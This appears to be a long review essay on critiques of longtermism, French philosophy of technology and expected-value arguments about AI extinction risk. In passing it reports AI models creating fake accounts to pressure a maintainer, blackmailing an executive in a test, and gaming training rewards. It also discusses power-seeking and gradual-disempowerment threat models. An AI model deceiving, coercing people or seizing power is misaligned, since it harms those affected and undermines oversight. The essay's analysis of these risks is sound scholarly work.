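4. The companies can then present their own enrichment as a service to humanity, as Musk did when he said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

The third step does not follow from the second. If AI will decide the future, it may be best to build it slowly or not at all, and Crary mentions that Yudkowsky wants to halt the research. Longtermism becomes an argument for building AI only if one adds that someone careless will build it otherwise, so careful people should build it first. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in search of a safer approach. Crary's critique would be stronger if she attacked that added premise directly.

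Anthropic's early funding fits her account better. According to Kessler, much of it came from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, all large donors to work on existential risk. People who feared that AI might kill everyone thus invested in a company that builds it. They may have been right to invest, but they had a financial interest in believing that they were.

Crary also told her audience that longtermism is older than effective altruism, although its defenders present it as having grown out of that movement. Bostrom joined an email list of Californian transhumanists as a graduate student, and Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement adopted the name. This history explains why technology investors found the ideas congenial.

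Part of Crary's talk was already out of date. She doubted that language models could become agents, because an agent must be able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She may still be right in that demanding sense. But the Claude model that created fake accounts during a British test in July 2026 pursued a goal through many steps, and whether it met her definition would have made little difference to the software maintainer it put under pressure.

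Crary's deeper objection is to the longtermists' method. In her 2023 article she argues that nobody can recognise a systematic injustice without knowing how it came about, and that people who compare amounts of well-being from the standpoint of the universe have set that knowledge aside. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer reply that effective altruists can assess protest movements as well as bednets. They are right in principle, since a calculation can include whatever historians discover. But a donor will find it much easier to put a number on a bednet than on the civil rights movement, so Crary has identified a real bias, though she overstates it when she claims that people using this method cannot recognise systematic injustice.

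The critics' questions about power are their strongest, because they don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, had given $480 million to longtermist causes by the time Kessler wrote. Crary points out that tax exemptions for such foundations take money out of public budgets, where voters could have had a say in how it was spent. Kent and Lazarus quote text messages from March 2022 in which MacAskill offered to introduce Musk to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner in buying Twitter. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money", and MacAskill thought that one to three billion dollars would be easy. Musk and MacAskill were among the very few people in a position to influence the purchase, though neither could have known how it would affect the long-term future.

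Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whom Fritz cites in Umbau, object that only a minority of people hold utilitarian or transhumanist views, yet people with such views dominate the study of extinction. They want democratic limits on what anyone may do in the name of preventing it. Such measures could be drastic. Bostrom, for example, has discussed worldwide surveillance as a defence against cheap weapons of mass destruction, while acknowledging that it could lead to totalitarian rule. Cremer and Kemp wrote as insiders who still considered themselves longtermists, "probs just not the techno utopian kind", as Cremer put it.

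At Delft, Crary proposed keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting the university departments that study society historically. Robeyns has long argued for a more radical measure, a limit on how much wealth anyone may own, partly because great fortunes buy political influence. Either proposal would weaken the donors but would not by itself put AI under public control. Governments would also need people who understand the systems, and many of those people have worked for the companies or taken grants from the foundations that the critics distrust.

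## French philosophers of technology: harm to thought and work

A government can control AI only if enough people can still judge what the systems do. Several French writers on technology fear that people are losing this ability because they hand over more and more of their reading, writing and thinking to machines. Some conclude that talk of superintelligence directs attention to the wrong danger. Dupuy is the main exception. He wants people to treat catastrophe as fated so that they will prevent it.

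### Remedy and poison

Much of the theory comes from Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who often started from a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth offers writing to the king of Egypt as a remedy for poor memory. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and recite things they haven't understood. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison.

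Alombert (2025) explains in *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »* that Stiegler applied the word to every technology that records something, from the alphabet to radio to digital data. He held that nobody can think without such aids, because a mind depends on symbols that people share and store outside their heads. People therefore can't give up the poison, and can only try to design and use these technologies so that they do more good than harm.

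Stiegler called the harm "proletarianisation". He took the term from Marx but used it to mean a loss of knowledge rather than income. A weaver knows how to weave, and an engineer builds that knowledge into a loom. The weaver then tends the loom, stops practising, and eventually can no longer weave without it. Stiegler's test is whether people can take the knowledge back. A reader can learn a written poem by heart, but someone who tends a machine all day has no similar way to recover the skill built into it.

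Stiegler took the fear of human extinction seriously. In *Dans la disruption* (2016), he repeatedly returns to Florian, a fifteen-year-old who says that his generation believes it is one of the last and no longer dreams of having a family or a career. Stiegler thought adults should face this despair instead of soothing it. He died before ChatGPT existed and before many Europeans had heard of longtermism, so the view that extinction is the wrong thing to fear comes from later writers.

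### When machines write

Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8 who worked with Stiegler, has applied his ideas to language models.

1. People who write draw on their own memories and imagine a reader, so no two of them would write quite the same thing.
2. A language model calculates likely sequences of words from a huge mass of existing text, so it favours what is already common.
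3. People who let the model write for them exercise their memory and imagination less, and unusual expressions become rarer.
4. Cultures develop through unusual contributions, such as a new theorem or a new way of cooking.
5. Companies train later models on text that earlier models produced, which makes the results more uniform still.

Alombert's book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity", 2025) concludes that the real danger is the loss of "singularités idiomatiques", the ways in which each person's expression is their own, rather than the technological singularity, the moment when machines are supposed to surpass human beings. The entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine read this sentence back to her in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, a three-way conversation published on 2 June 2026 (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026). She told him that asking whether an algorithm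 is stupid or intelligent makes as little sense as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. By "stupidity" she meant a collective loss of meaning, as when AI-generated songs and papers make the good ones hard to find.

In an interview with Libération (2025), the writer Éric Sadin said that human speech is unpredictable even to the speaker, whereas a language model continues a sentence with the words that have most often followed in the past. He calls the result "thanatologos", a language of death.

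The claim that models can only reproduce what is common is the weakest part of the argument. Developers train a model to predict text and then reward it for solving problems, which can push it towards answers nobody has written before. Alombert gave her example of the new theorem a few weeks after an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. French philosophers also disagree about what the models do with language. *Robots parleurs* (Anselin, 2026) reviews a book by Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known on YouTube as Monsieur Phi, who thinks humans have lost their monopoly on language. According to Anselin, the systems seem to build an internal representation of what their text is about, rather than repeating fragments at random.

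As evidence of damage to people's minds, Alombert relies on a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. Only 18 returned for the session that tested the effect of switching methods. In July 2025 Alombert described the result as "cerebral atrophy", which is far too strong, since using the brain less during a task does not necessarily damage it. By June 2026 she had conceded that the study might not be representative.

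Her evidence about training data also needs a qualification. She cites a 2024 article in *Nature* in which models got worse when trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Other researchers have since found that keeping the original human texts in the training data can largely prevent this decline.

None of this resolves her worry about uniformity. Even a model capable of great originality might make a culture duller if hundreds of millions of people ask the same few systems to write things like wedding speeches.

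### Work, and who takes part

Sadin expects the same systems to destroy jobs without creating others. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that new technology creates occupations as well as abolishing them, but Sadin thinks this is no longer true. He argues that machines drove people from farms and factories into services, but AI can do the intellectual work that makes up most service jobs, and there is no fourth sector to move to. He told Libération that services provide more than 70% of the world's jobs. That is about right for rich countries, but the worldwide figure is closer to half.

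The usual reply, that nobody in 1900 could have named the jobs of 2000 either, is weaker than it once was. Displaced workers could then move to tasks that machines were bad at. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every intellectual task, employers will have little reason to hire people for the new jobs.

Sadin calls the outcome "anhumanité", a period of history in which people intervene less and less in the course of events. In an October 2025 interview, he gave people two or three years to insist on a say in their own affairs before it would be "definitively too late". He did not mention superintelligence, transhumanism or longtermism in the interview. But he fears a drastic and permanent loss, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers such losses even if everyone survives. The two men would disagree about what had been lost, since Bostrom cares about humanity's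 potential and Sadin about people's part in running their own lives.

Sadin also does not blame technology companies alone. He describes a coalition in which companies want profits, politicians want growth, employers want lower costs, and billions of users want an easier life. This account explains more than one that blames a few billionaires, and it makes the problem look harder to solve, because the people who are supposed to resist are also customers.

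Alombert puts more of the blame on ownership. She thinks algorithms become poisonous when near-monopolies design them to capture attention and replace people, and she contrasts ChatGPT with Wikipedia, where contributors debate and correct each other's work. In *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* (2024), she and Gaël Giraud, an economist and Jesuit priest, proposed making the large AI companies pay into a common fund under democratic control. They argue that these companies have taken the work of authors and volunteers without helping to renew it. The fund would finance good new content and collaborative platforms. As Alombert describes it, the proposal involves no forecast about superintelligence.

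Such a fund could help some writers, translators and composers who would otherwise stop to continue their work. But it would not limit what the companies build, and creators who depended on it would have an interest in the companies' growth.

### The myth of the robot

*L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (Alombert, 2025) appeared on 11 February, the last day of an international AI summit in Paris. In it, Alombert calls transhumanism the main ideology of Silicon Valley and describes the idea of a coming superintelligence as a "mythology". She finds the same mythology in the March 2023 pause letter, which warned about digital minds.

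Alombert takes the criticism from two earlier philosophers. Gilbert Simondon complained in 1958 that people imagine the robot as a double of man, with a soul and a life of its own, although people design, make and use it. In 1980 Georges Canguilhem added that phrases such as "artificial brain" had turned from scientific models into advertising, and that they hid the decision-makers behind an anonymous machine. Alombert says that neither view requires denying that digital technology is dangerous. She thinks people should ask what automated writing does to minds and societies, instead of whether machines will think.

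Canguilhem's warning is a good one. An official who tells a family that "the algorithm" has refused their benefits is hiding a choice somebody made. But the warning fits the pause letter badly, because the signatories addressed the decision-makers and asked them to stop. They also shared Alombert's worries about propaganda and jobs.

Alombert is right about the historical link between transhumanism and worry about AI extinction risk. The forum essay *Transhumanism and AI* recalls that Yudkowsky was discussing the subject in transhumanist circles at the age of twenty. It says transhumanists began to worry because their hopes for humanity would be worth nothing if humanity disappeared. Alombert does not mention longtermism in the 2026 conversation, so her objection is to the idea of a thinking machine rather than to counting future lives.

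The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, of the Sorbonne, criticized the idea of the singularity in *The Myth of the Singularity* (2017). Believers in the singularity often appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia replies that a past trend is not a law of nature, and that making a computer faster does not by itself make it more intelligent. He argues that machines learn within categories that people have given them and cannot invent new concepts. He compares the singularity to Gnosticism, the ancient belief that the spirit can escape from a flawed material world. He also calls the technology companies arsonist firefighters because they warn of a danger while contributing to it.

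Ganascia wrote about superintelligence and transhumanism by name, but Oxford philosophers were only just naming longtermism when the book appeared. His point about Moore's law was sound, but progress continued, partly because companies bought far more chips. His claim that machines cannot invent was reasonable in 2017 but is very hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. His rejection of the singularity also does not settle the question in his subtitle, which is whether we should fear artificial intelligence. Someone can reject the singularity completely and still think that a capable system with access to laboratories and power grids could do enormous damage.

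Many French specialists still share this suspicion about the companies' motives. Laurence Devillers, who also teaches at the Sorbonne, repeated it in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025).

### Profit robots

The neuroscientist Romain Brette grants much more to the people who fear AI. In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, he denies that ChatGPT understands language, since it has never seen or tasted the bananas it writes about. But he says this doesn't matter, because a system that optimises a fixed criterion and has powerful means of acting in the world might harm people without a mind or ill will.

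Brette objects that such systems already exist. A modern multinational company, which he calls a "profit robot", is a human creation designed to maximise profit. It has no intentions or moral principles, and it treats the law as a cost. The shareholders of these companies are mostly other institutions with the same goal. The companies spend heavily on influencing customers and legislators, and they are too international for any one state to control. Oil companies, for example, are preparing to drill where Arctic ice has melted. Brette therefore thinks that stories of evil AI are a distraction, and that the reasonable worry is that AI will give more power to machines that are already out of control.

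His main example is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to cheat in American pollution tests. He writes that the company is not owned by humans and decided "autonomously" to break the law. But the Porsche and Piëch families control more than half of the votes, and engineers and managers made the decision. Researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road, regulators acted on the discrepancy with the test results, and courts sent some of the people responsible to prison.

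The case shows how much even a badly behaved company depends on people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or be frightened by the prospect of jail. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would remove those checks, and Brette's comparison suggests that a profit robot without employees would be considerably harder to stop than Volkswagen. The comparison also makes the danger from AI easier to believe, because it is well known that an organisation can pursue a harmful goal that few of its members would choose.

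### Official France and signs of change

French officials were not much more worried about extinction than the philosophers were. In March 2024 a government commission led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion gave the risk little weight. It rejected both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism about AI, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. It recommended spending about €5 billion a year on AI for five years, and its 25 recommendations dealt mostly with investment, computing power, training and access to data.

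A counter-report accused the commission of leaving out people with expertise in AI safety. The membership supports the complaint. The commissioners included Yann LeCun of Meta, who had called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. Both knew the technology extremely well but worked for companies that a stricter policy would have restrained. Parliament's own technology office was similarly unalarmed at the end of 2024. Its summary, published by the Sénat, listed "irrational anxieties" about AI alongside excessive expectations.

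By 2026 there were signs of a change. On 2 May, after Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, the geopolitical journal *Le Grand Continent* published a long translated interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who wants nobody to build superintelligence. In *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*, introduced and annotated by Storchan (2026), Yampolskiy says AI could replace human beings and perhaps destroy them. He combines Sadin's grievance with the fear of extinction, complaining that nobody asked the rest of the planet to agree either to these experiments or to the automation of its work.

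Storchan did not endorse Yampolskiy uncritically. In the notes, Storchan points out, for example, that a famous test in which a model blackmailed a company executive in 96% of runs took place in an artificial setting that left the model few ethical options. The notes are less reliable on Yampolskiy's own position. Storchan distinguishes between safety, which protects people from a model's behaviour, and security, which protects models from misuse, and places Yampolskiy in the security camp. But Yampolskiy says in the interview that no malicious human is needed, because an agent decides for itself what to do.

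Smaller publications also brought the two sides together. *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*, an issue edited by Jahier for the Belgian research group Gresea, includes interviews with both Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development, and the technology critics of Le Mouton numérique. A volume on AI that Alombert helped to edit, announced by EUR ArTeC (2025), includes a contribution by Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who had earlier written a book about making AI reliably beneficial. Hoang's Tournesol project, which lets users rate videos for their public value, is one of Alombert's favourite examples of a good algorithm. These publications don't show a French consensus that AI might cause extinction, but the two worries are discussed together more often than they were in 2024.

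### Who can still check the machine?

The worries may belong together for a deeper reason, which the French writers themselves supply.

1. To control a system, people have to notice when it goes wrong and be able to do without it.
2. Both abilities depend on skills that people keep only by practising them.
3. People who hand a task to a machine usually stop practising it.
4. So the more work a society hands over, the less able it becomes to control the systems that do the work.

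In his conversation with Alombert, Henri Verdier, France's former ambassador for digital affairs, gave the example of French naval officers, who begin their training on a sailing ship. He thinks people must master the history of a technology to remain in charge of it.

A grimmer case is the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed in June 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had very little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died.

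There is some evidence for AI too. In 2025 researchers reported on Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the system, doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Stiegler would have predicted this fall, but other things may have changed in the same months, so the study does not prove that the doctors lost skill.

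Some AI risk researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit of Prague and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people to work, vote, fight and create. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, people could permanently lose their influence without any machine rebelling. This loss is close to Sadin's "anhumanité", except that Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an existential risk.

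The argument does not cover every case. A laboratory might lose control of a system within days, even if everyone outside it could still write essays and read maps. Retaining skills also helps only with tasks that people could once do. If an AI designs a molecule by a method no chemist has ever mastered, chemists have no earlier knowledge to recover, and somebody must find another way to check the result. A society might also lose many skills, such as shoeing horses, without coming to harm.

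The two concerns also need partly different remedies. A treaty against superintelligence would leave today's chatbots in classrooms. Teaching children to write by hand would not stop an American company from building superintelligence, and public ownership, which Alombert favours, would not bring an uncontrollable system under control.

Yet several of Alombert's proposals would serve both purposes. She considers general AI economically, ecologically and socially unsustainable, and adds that autonomous agents are easy to hijack. She prefers small, specialised models for tasks that people have jointly decided to automate. She distrusts talk of "alignment" while companies choose the values, and asks why they may release a system to millions of people without first studying its side effects, as drug makers must. Someone who fears extinction could support requiring such studies without accepting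 her criticism of superintelligence.

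## Can tiny probabilities of enormous losses guide action?

A critic can accept that future people matter and that AI might kill everyone, and still reject the longtermist calculation, because it also requires a figure for how much a given sum of money lowers the risk. Nobody has measured that. Longtermists answer that the future is so large that almost any figure would justify the spending. Many critics find this answer more worrying than the missing measurement.

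### How little is enough

GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a 2026 grant of $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. At that rate, $1 billion, roughly what GiveWell expects to grant in all of 2026, would save about 243,000 people.

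If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $1 billion of AI safety work does as much good as the nets when it lowers the risk of extinction by 243,000 divided by 10²⁴, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is about one chance in four quintillion. The table gives the break-even points for smaller futures and compares the nets with Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000.

| Lives counted | Reduction in risk that matches the nets | Good done if the guess is right, compared with the nets |
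|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate) | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 41 trillion times as much |
| 10¹² (a 1% risk of extinction in every century, for ever) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 41 times as much |
| 10¹¹ (births over the next thousand years) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 times as much |
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | a third as much |

No evidence could confirm or refute an effect as small as the one in the top row. If the risk without the money is 0.1%, a researcher counting catastrophes would need about 10³⁵ Earths that received the money and as many that did not to detect the difference. Indirect evidence, such as a safety technique catching more failures in the laboratory, might justify the belief that the danger has fallen by a tenth or a thousandth, but no experiment can distinguish a reduction of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ from no reduction or a slight increase.

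Counting would be impractical for the bottom row too, since it would take about nine million Earths in each group. But if the risk is 5%, lowering it by 3 in 100,000 removes about 1/1,600 of it, and engineers can at least argue sensibly about whether $1 billion would achieve that.

### Guesses and measurements

Wenzlhuemer, in *Dreaming in millennia* (2026), compares longtermist arithmetic with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy could communicate with us. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share that have planets, the share of those planets that could support life, and so on. Almost every factor is unknown or comes from a single example, the Earth. He writes that the equation "structures ignorance so that it resembles knowledge". The comparison fits longtermist estimates of the future population well and the guess about what $1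 billion buys even better.

In *Against longtermism*, Vaden Masrani (2020), a computer scientist influenced by Karl Popper, objects to comparing such guesses with real measurements. He points out that an engineer who uses expected value to steer a robot can learn the probabilities from experience, as the robot bumps into walls. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety was not learned from experience, but they use it in the same formula as the figure for bednets and express both results in lives saved.

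The Congo grant illustrates what Masrani means by measurement, because someone would probably have noticed if the nets had not worked. GiveWell checked its assumptions against a national survey, which showed that malaria infections had fallen by close to the predicted amount. It also hired a Congolese firm to ask households whether they had received nets. Nets there lasted only 18 to 24 months, so GiveWell is paying for more frequent distribution in several provinces.

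Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, makes this lack of feedback his main objection in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. One person may believe that AI safety work lowers the risk by 5% and another that it lowers it by 10⁻¹⁹%, and he sees no way to decide between them. Longtermists do not need to decide, because with Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future lives the lower figure still gives 10³⁷ expected lives saved. Chugg understates this problem. He takes an early version of Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, with 10¹⁵ future people, divides the effect of the money by a hundred, and says that AI safety would still be more than twice as good as bednets. On those figures it would be several hundred times as good.

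Following Popper, Chugg thinks people improve their moral ideas mainly by acting on them and correcting what goes wrong, which they cannot do if the results arrive in a thousand years. Masrani quotes Popper's advice to fight concrete evils such as hunger and disease, on which people agree more easily than on an ideal society. This advice still allows work on preventing extinction. Chugg would keep nuclear war and pandemics among effective altruists' priorities, because those dangers exist whatever one assumes about the number of future people. A Popperian could say the same of the dangers of AI systems that researchers can test today.

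Critics in the German debate borrowed selectively from these writers. In *A Harmful Idea*, for example, Torres cites Masrani and Chugg as people who have seen how dangerous longtermism could become. But Torres also puts the chance of human extinction this century at "perhaps between 15 and 25 percent", the kind of number that Masrani and Chugg consider invented.

A reader of Chugg's post replied that forecasters have track records, so we can check whether events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. The reader conceded that such checks mean little for very small probabilities, certainly at 10⁻¹⁹ and perhaps even at 1 in 1,000. This is a reasonable defence of estimates like 5%, but it doesn't support a donor who relies on the top row of the table.

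Masrani argues, more radically, that the future has no expected size. There are infinitely many possible futures, because for any future in which somebody shouts a number, there is another in which they shout a higher one. The share of an infinite collection that has some feature depends on how the collection is arranged. If black and white balls alternate forever, half seem to be black, but if the same balls are rearranged with two black ones after each white one, two thirds seem to be black. Readers rightly objected that by this logic nobody could give a die a one-in-six chance of landing on four, since somebody might shout any number while it rolled. A person who tosses a coin until it comes up heads also faces infinitely many possible outcomes, yet the expected number of tosses is two.

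Masrani's *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* adds a better example, the Pasadena game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that happens on the first toss, losing $2 if on the second, winning $2.67 if on the third, losing $4 if on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on, which adds up to about 0.69. But the same terms can add up to 0.35, or to any other number, if they are put in a different order, and nothing in the game favours one order. Someone who sees even a tiny chance of playing the game after ordering a pizza therefore cannot calculate the expected value of ordering the pizza.

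Masrani avoids this problem by treating probabilities as tools. People assign each face of a die a one-in-six chance because doing so is useful, and they may ignore the Pasadena game for the same reason. He admits that longtermists can also treat probabilities this way, but says they must then defend their assumptions with data or a physical theory. His argument about infinity therefore returns to his original complaint that longtermists have no data.

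### Effects that nobody can foresee

Wenzlhuemer also doubts that anyone can trace the effects of an action over millennia. He compares longtermists to Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who predicts that the fall of a galactic empire will bring 30,000 years of barbarism and arranges events to shorten this to 1,000. Asimov could stipulate that Seldon's equations work. Citing work by the philosophers Amanda Askell and Sven Neth, Wenzlhuemer notes that in real complex systems, present conditions matter less the further ahead one looks. Greaves and MacAskill give an example that supports his doubt. Longtermists in the Middle Ages would probably never have thought of speeding up science, which may have been the most useful thing they could do.

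However, the long-term effect of extinction is easier to foresee. We can know without Seldon's equations that if everyone dies in 2040, there will be no people in the year 10,000. A longtermist has to forecast the next few decades and then assume that the survivors will last a very long time. Wenzlhuemer's objection is stronger against the assumption about survivors, which he disputes by drawing on the philosopher David Thorstad. If the danger never passes, as Anders expected of the atomic bomb, a longtermist can count only the trillion lives in the second row of the table.

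Thorstad (2021) concludes in *The scope of longtermism* that longtermism holds for fewer decisions than its supporters think. The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* goes further and gives no weight to the well-being of anyone who might exist in a billion years, because every action has too many possible consequences by then. It allows guesses about the next hundred years and perhaps the next thousand. The third row of the table uses that horizon, and AI safety still does four times as much good as bednets there if Greaves and MacAskill's guess is right. Ignoring the very distant future therefore removes the absurd multiples but does not necessarily change where the money should go.

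It is harder to know whether the money helps at all. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a shopping trip's unknown effects on later births are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. But AI safety work has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

They may be right, but the people who feared AI and invested in Anthropic may have added to the danger. Suppose $1 billion has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, the spending saves 200 quadrillion lives in expectation. If the percentages are reversed, it destroys 200 quadrillion. Nobody can tell 51% from 49% on a question like this, so the calculation gives very little guidance.

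Greaves and MacAskill reply that a society that doesn't know how to help the far future could pay for research into what works, or save its money until it knows more. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with part of it to be paid out after 200 years, and the two funds grew to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. They argue that a critic who claims nothing can be done for the far future would have to show that research and saving are nearly useless too. This answer is good in general but weaker for AI, because the danger may arrive in ten years, long before such a fund pays out.

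### Pascal's mugger

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any ordinary, near-certain good. In Bostrom's illustration, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a magical reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it makes it worth handing over the wallet. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the mugger promises a larger reward.

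Critics think longtermists do the same when they answer every doubt about AI by positing a larger future. Masrani observes that somebody could invent "super x-risks" with still higher stakes, and work on existential risk would then lose its funding just as bednets had. Some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could escape the death of our universe by tunnelling into another one, and could perhaps repeat this for ever. Since we cannot be certain this is impossible, Torres says, longtermists should put infinity into their calculations. But then any chance of securing such a future has infinite expected value, and longtermists can no longer use expected value to rank a 5% chance above one of 10⁻¹⁹.

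Yet rejecting fanaticism is hard to do without accepting something else that looks wrong. Suppose someone can save one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten people seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. Each step multiplies the number of lives by ten and makes success one per cent less likely than before. After 2,000 steps, the chance is about 2 in a billion and the number of lives is a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. A person who would rather save the one life has to refuse some step, though each looks like an excellent trade. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out a dilemma of this kind in 2021, and longtermists often cite it as a reason to accept some fanaticism.

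Christian Tarsney suggests a solution in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). He points out that the standard axioms of rational choice do not require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved, even if each life is equally valuable. He proposes the weaker requirement that a person choose one option over another if, for every level of value, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one. Because people are already very unsure how much value the world will contain, this rule agrees with expected value in many ordinary cases, but it does not oblige anyone to pursue an enormous gain when the chance is small enough. It would therefore not be irrational for a donor to choose bednets over the top row of the table, or to choose AI safety instead.

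### When the risk is a few per cent

Many AI researchers think the danger is much greater than that. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. Both sets of estimates predate the AI advances of 2026.

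These figures are still guesses. Researchers asked about extinction from AI in general gave a median of 5%, while others in the same survey, asked about extinction because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. But even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is large enough to matter. If $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, it saves about 304,000 of the people now alive in expectation, slightly more than bednets would. If the risk is 5%, it saves four million.

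High estimates of the danger answer only part of the objection, because they don't show what a donation will achieve. Even at a 5% risk, the whole $1 billion has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of making the difference, and a single $100 donation has a 1 in 20 billion chance. Acting on such small chances need not be fanatical. People wear seat belts, although a European's chance of dying on the roads in any given week is about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with voting applies to the small donor.

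Huw Price, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge who has also held a post at the University of Bonn, thinks critics ask for too much proof. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people may ignore it. An emergency department treats many false alarms as possible heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. When the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday, he called their dismissal "little short of reckless", because he thinks people must be far more certain to dismiss the danger than to investigate it.

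Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned in January 1986 that its seals might fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers aimed at a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group had data from many launches. The shuttles eventually suffered two disasters in 135 flights, so the engineers' guess was much closer. Estimates without statistics can therefore be useful when they come from people who understand the machine. But nobody fully understands today's AI systems in that way, and after an extinction there would be no record to compare with the estimates.

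Price counts only the eight billion people alive and the biosphere, so his argument does not need 10²⁴ future lives. But it covers only when people may ignore a danger, not how much they should spend on it. His rule also sets no minimum probability, so if the stakes were large enough, it would apply to a risk of 10⁻¹⁹, and the problem of Pascal's mugging would return. Price replies that people can rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible, and that the estimates for AI are far from tiny anyway. This is sensible, but it makes his case depend on those estimates.

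Even people who, like Dupuy, distrust probabilities altogether cannot avoid judging how likely the danger is when doing nothing is one of the options. A government that cares only about the living and spends its $1 billion on bednets acts as if AI safety work would lower the risk by less than 3 in 100,000. Chugg replied to his readers that numbers for unknowable events give a false sense of security, and that people should expect to make mistakes and keep the ability to correct them. That is good advice for most policies, but nobody can correct extinction afterwards, so someone who values correction above all has a strong reason to avoid it.

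### Would an AI want that much power?

If the case for AI safety rests on a risk of a few per cent, the reasons for believing in that risk become very important. One of the best-known arguments comes from the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In 2021 he gave each step a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps were true:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans (65%).
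2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems with wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. They will end up taking power from humanity as a whole (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

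Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, which underlies the steps about wrong goals and power in Carlsmith's argument. The thesis holds that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument requires the much stronger claim that many AI systems would seek power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity.

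Defenders of that claim point to mistakes in training. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everybody tumours to test treatments. Thorstad answers that these examples involve very simple systems or crude instructions. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, and it refused for the right reasons.

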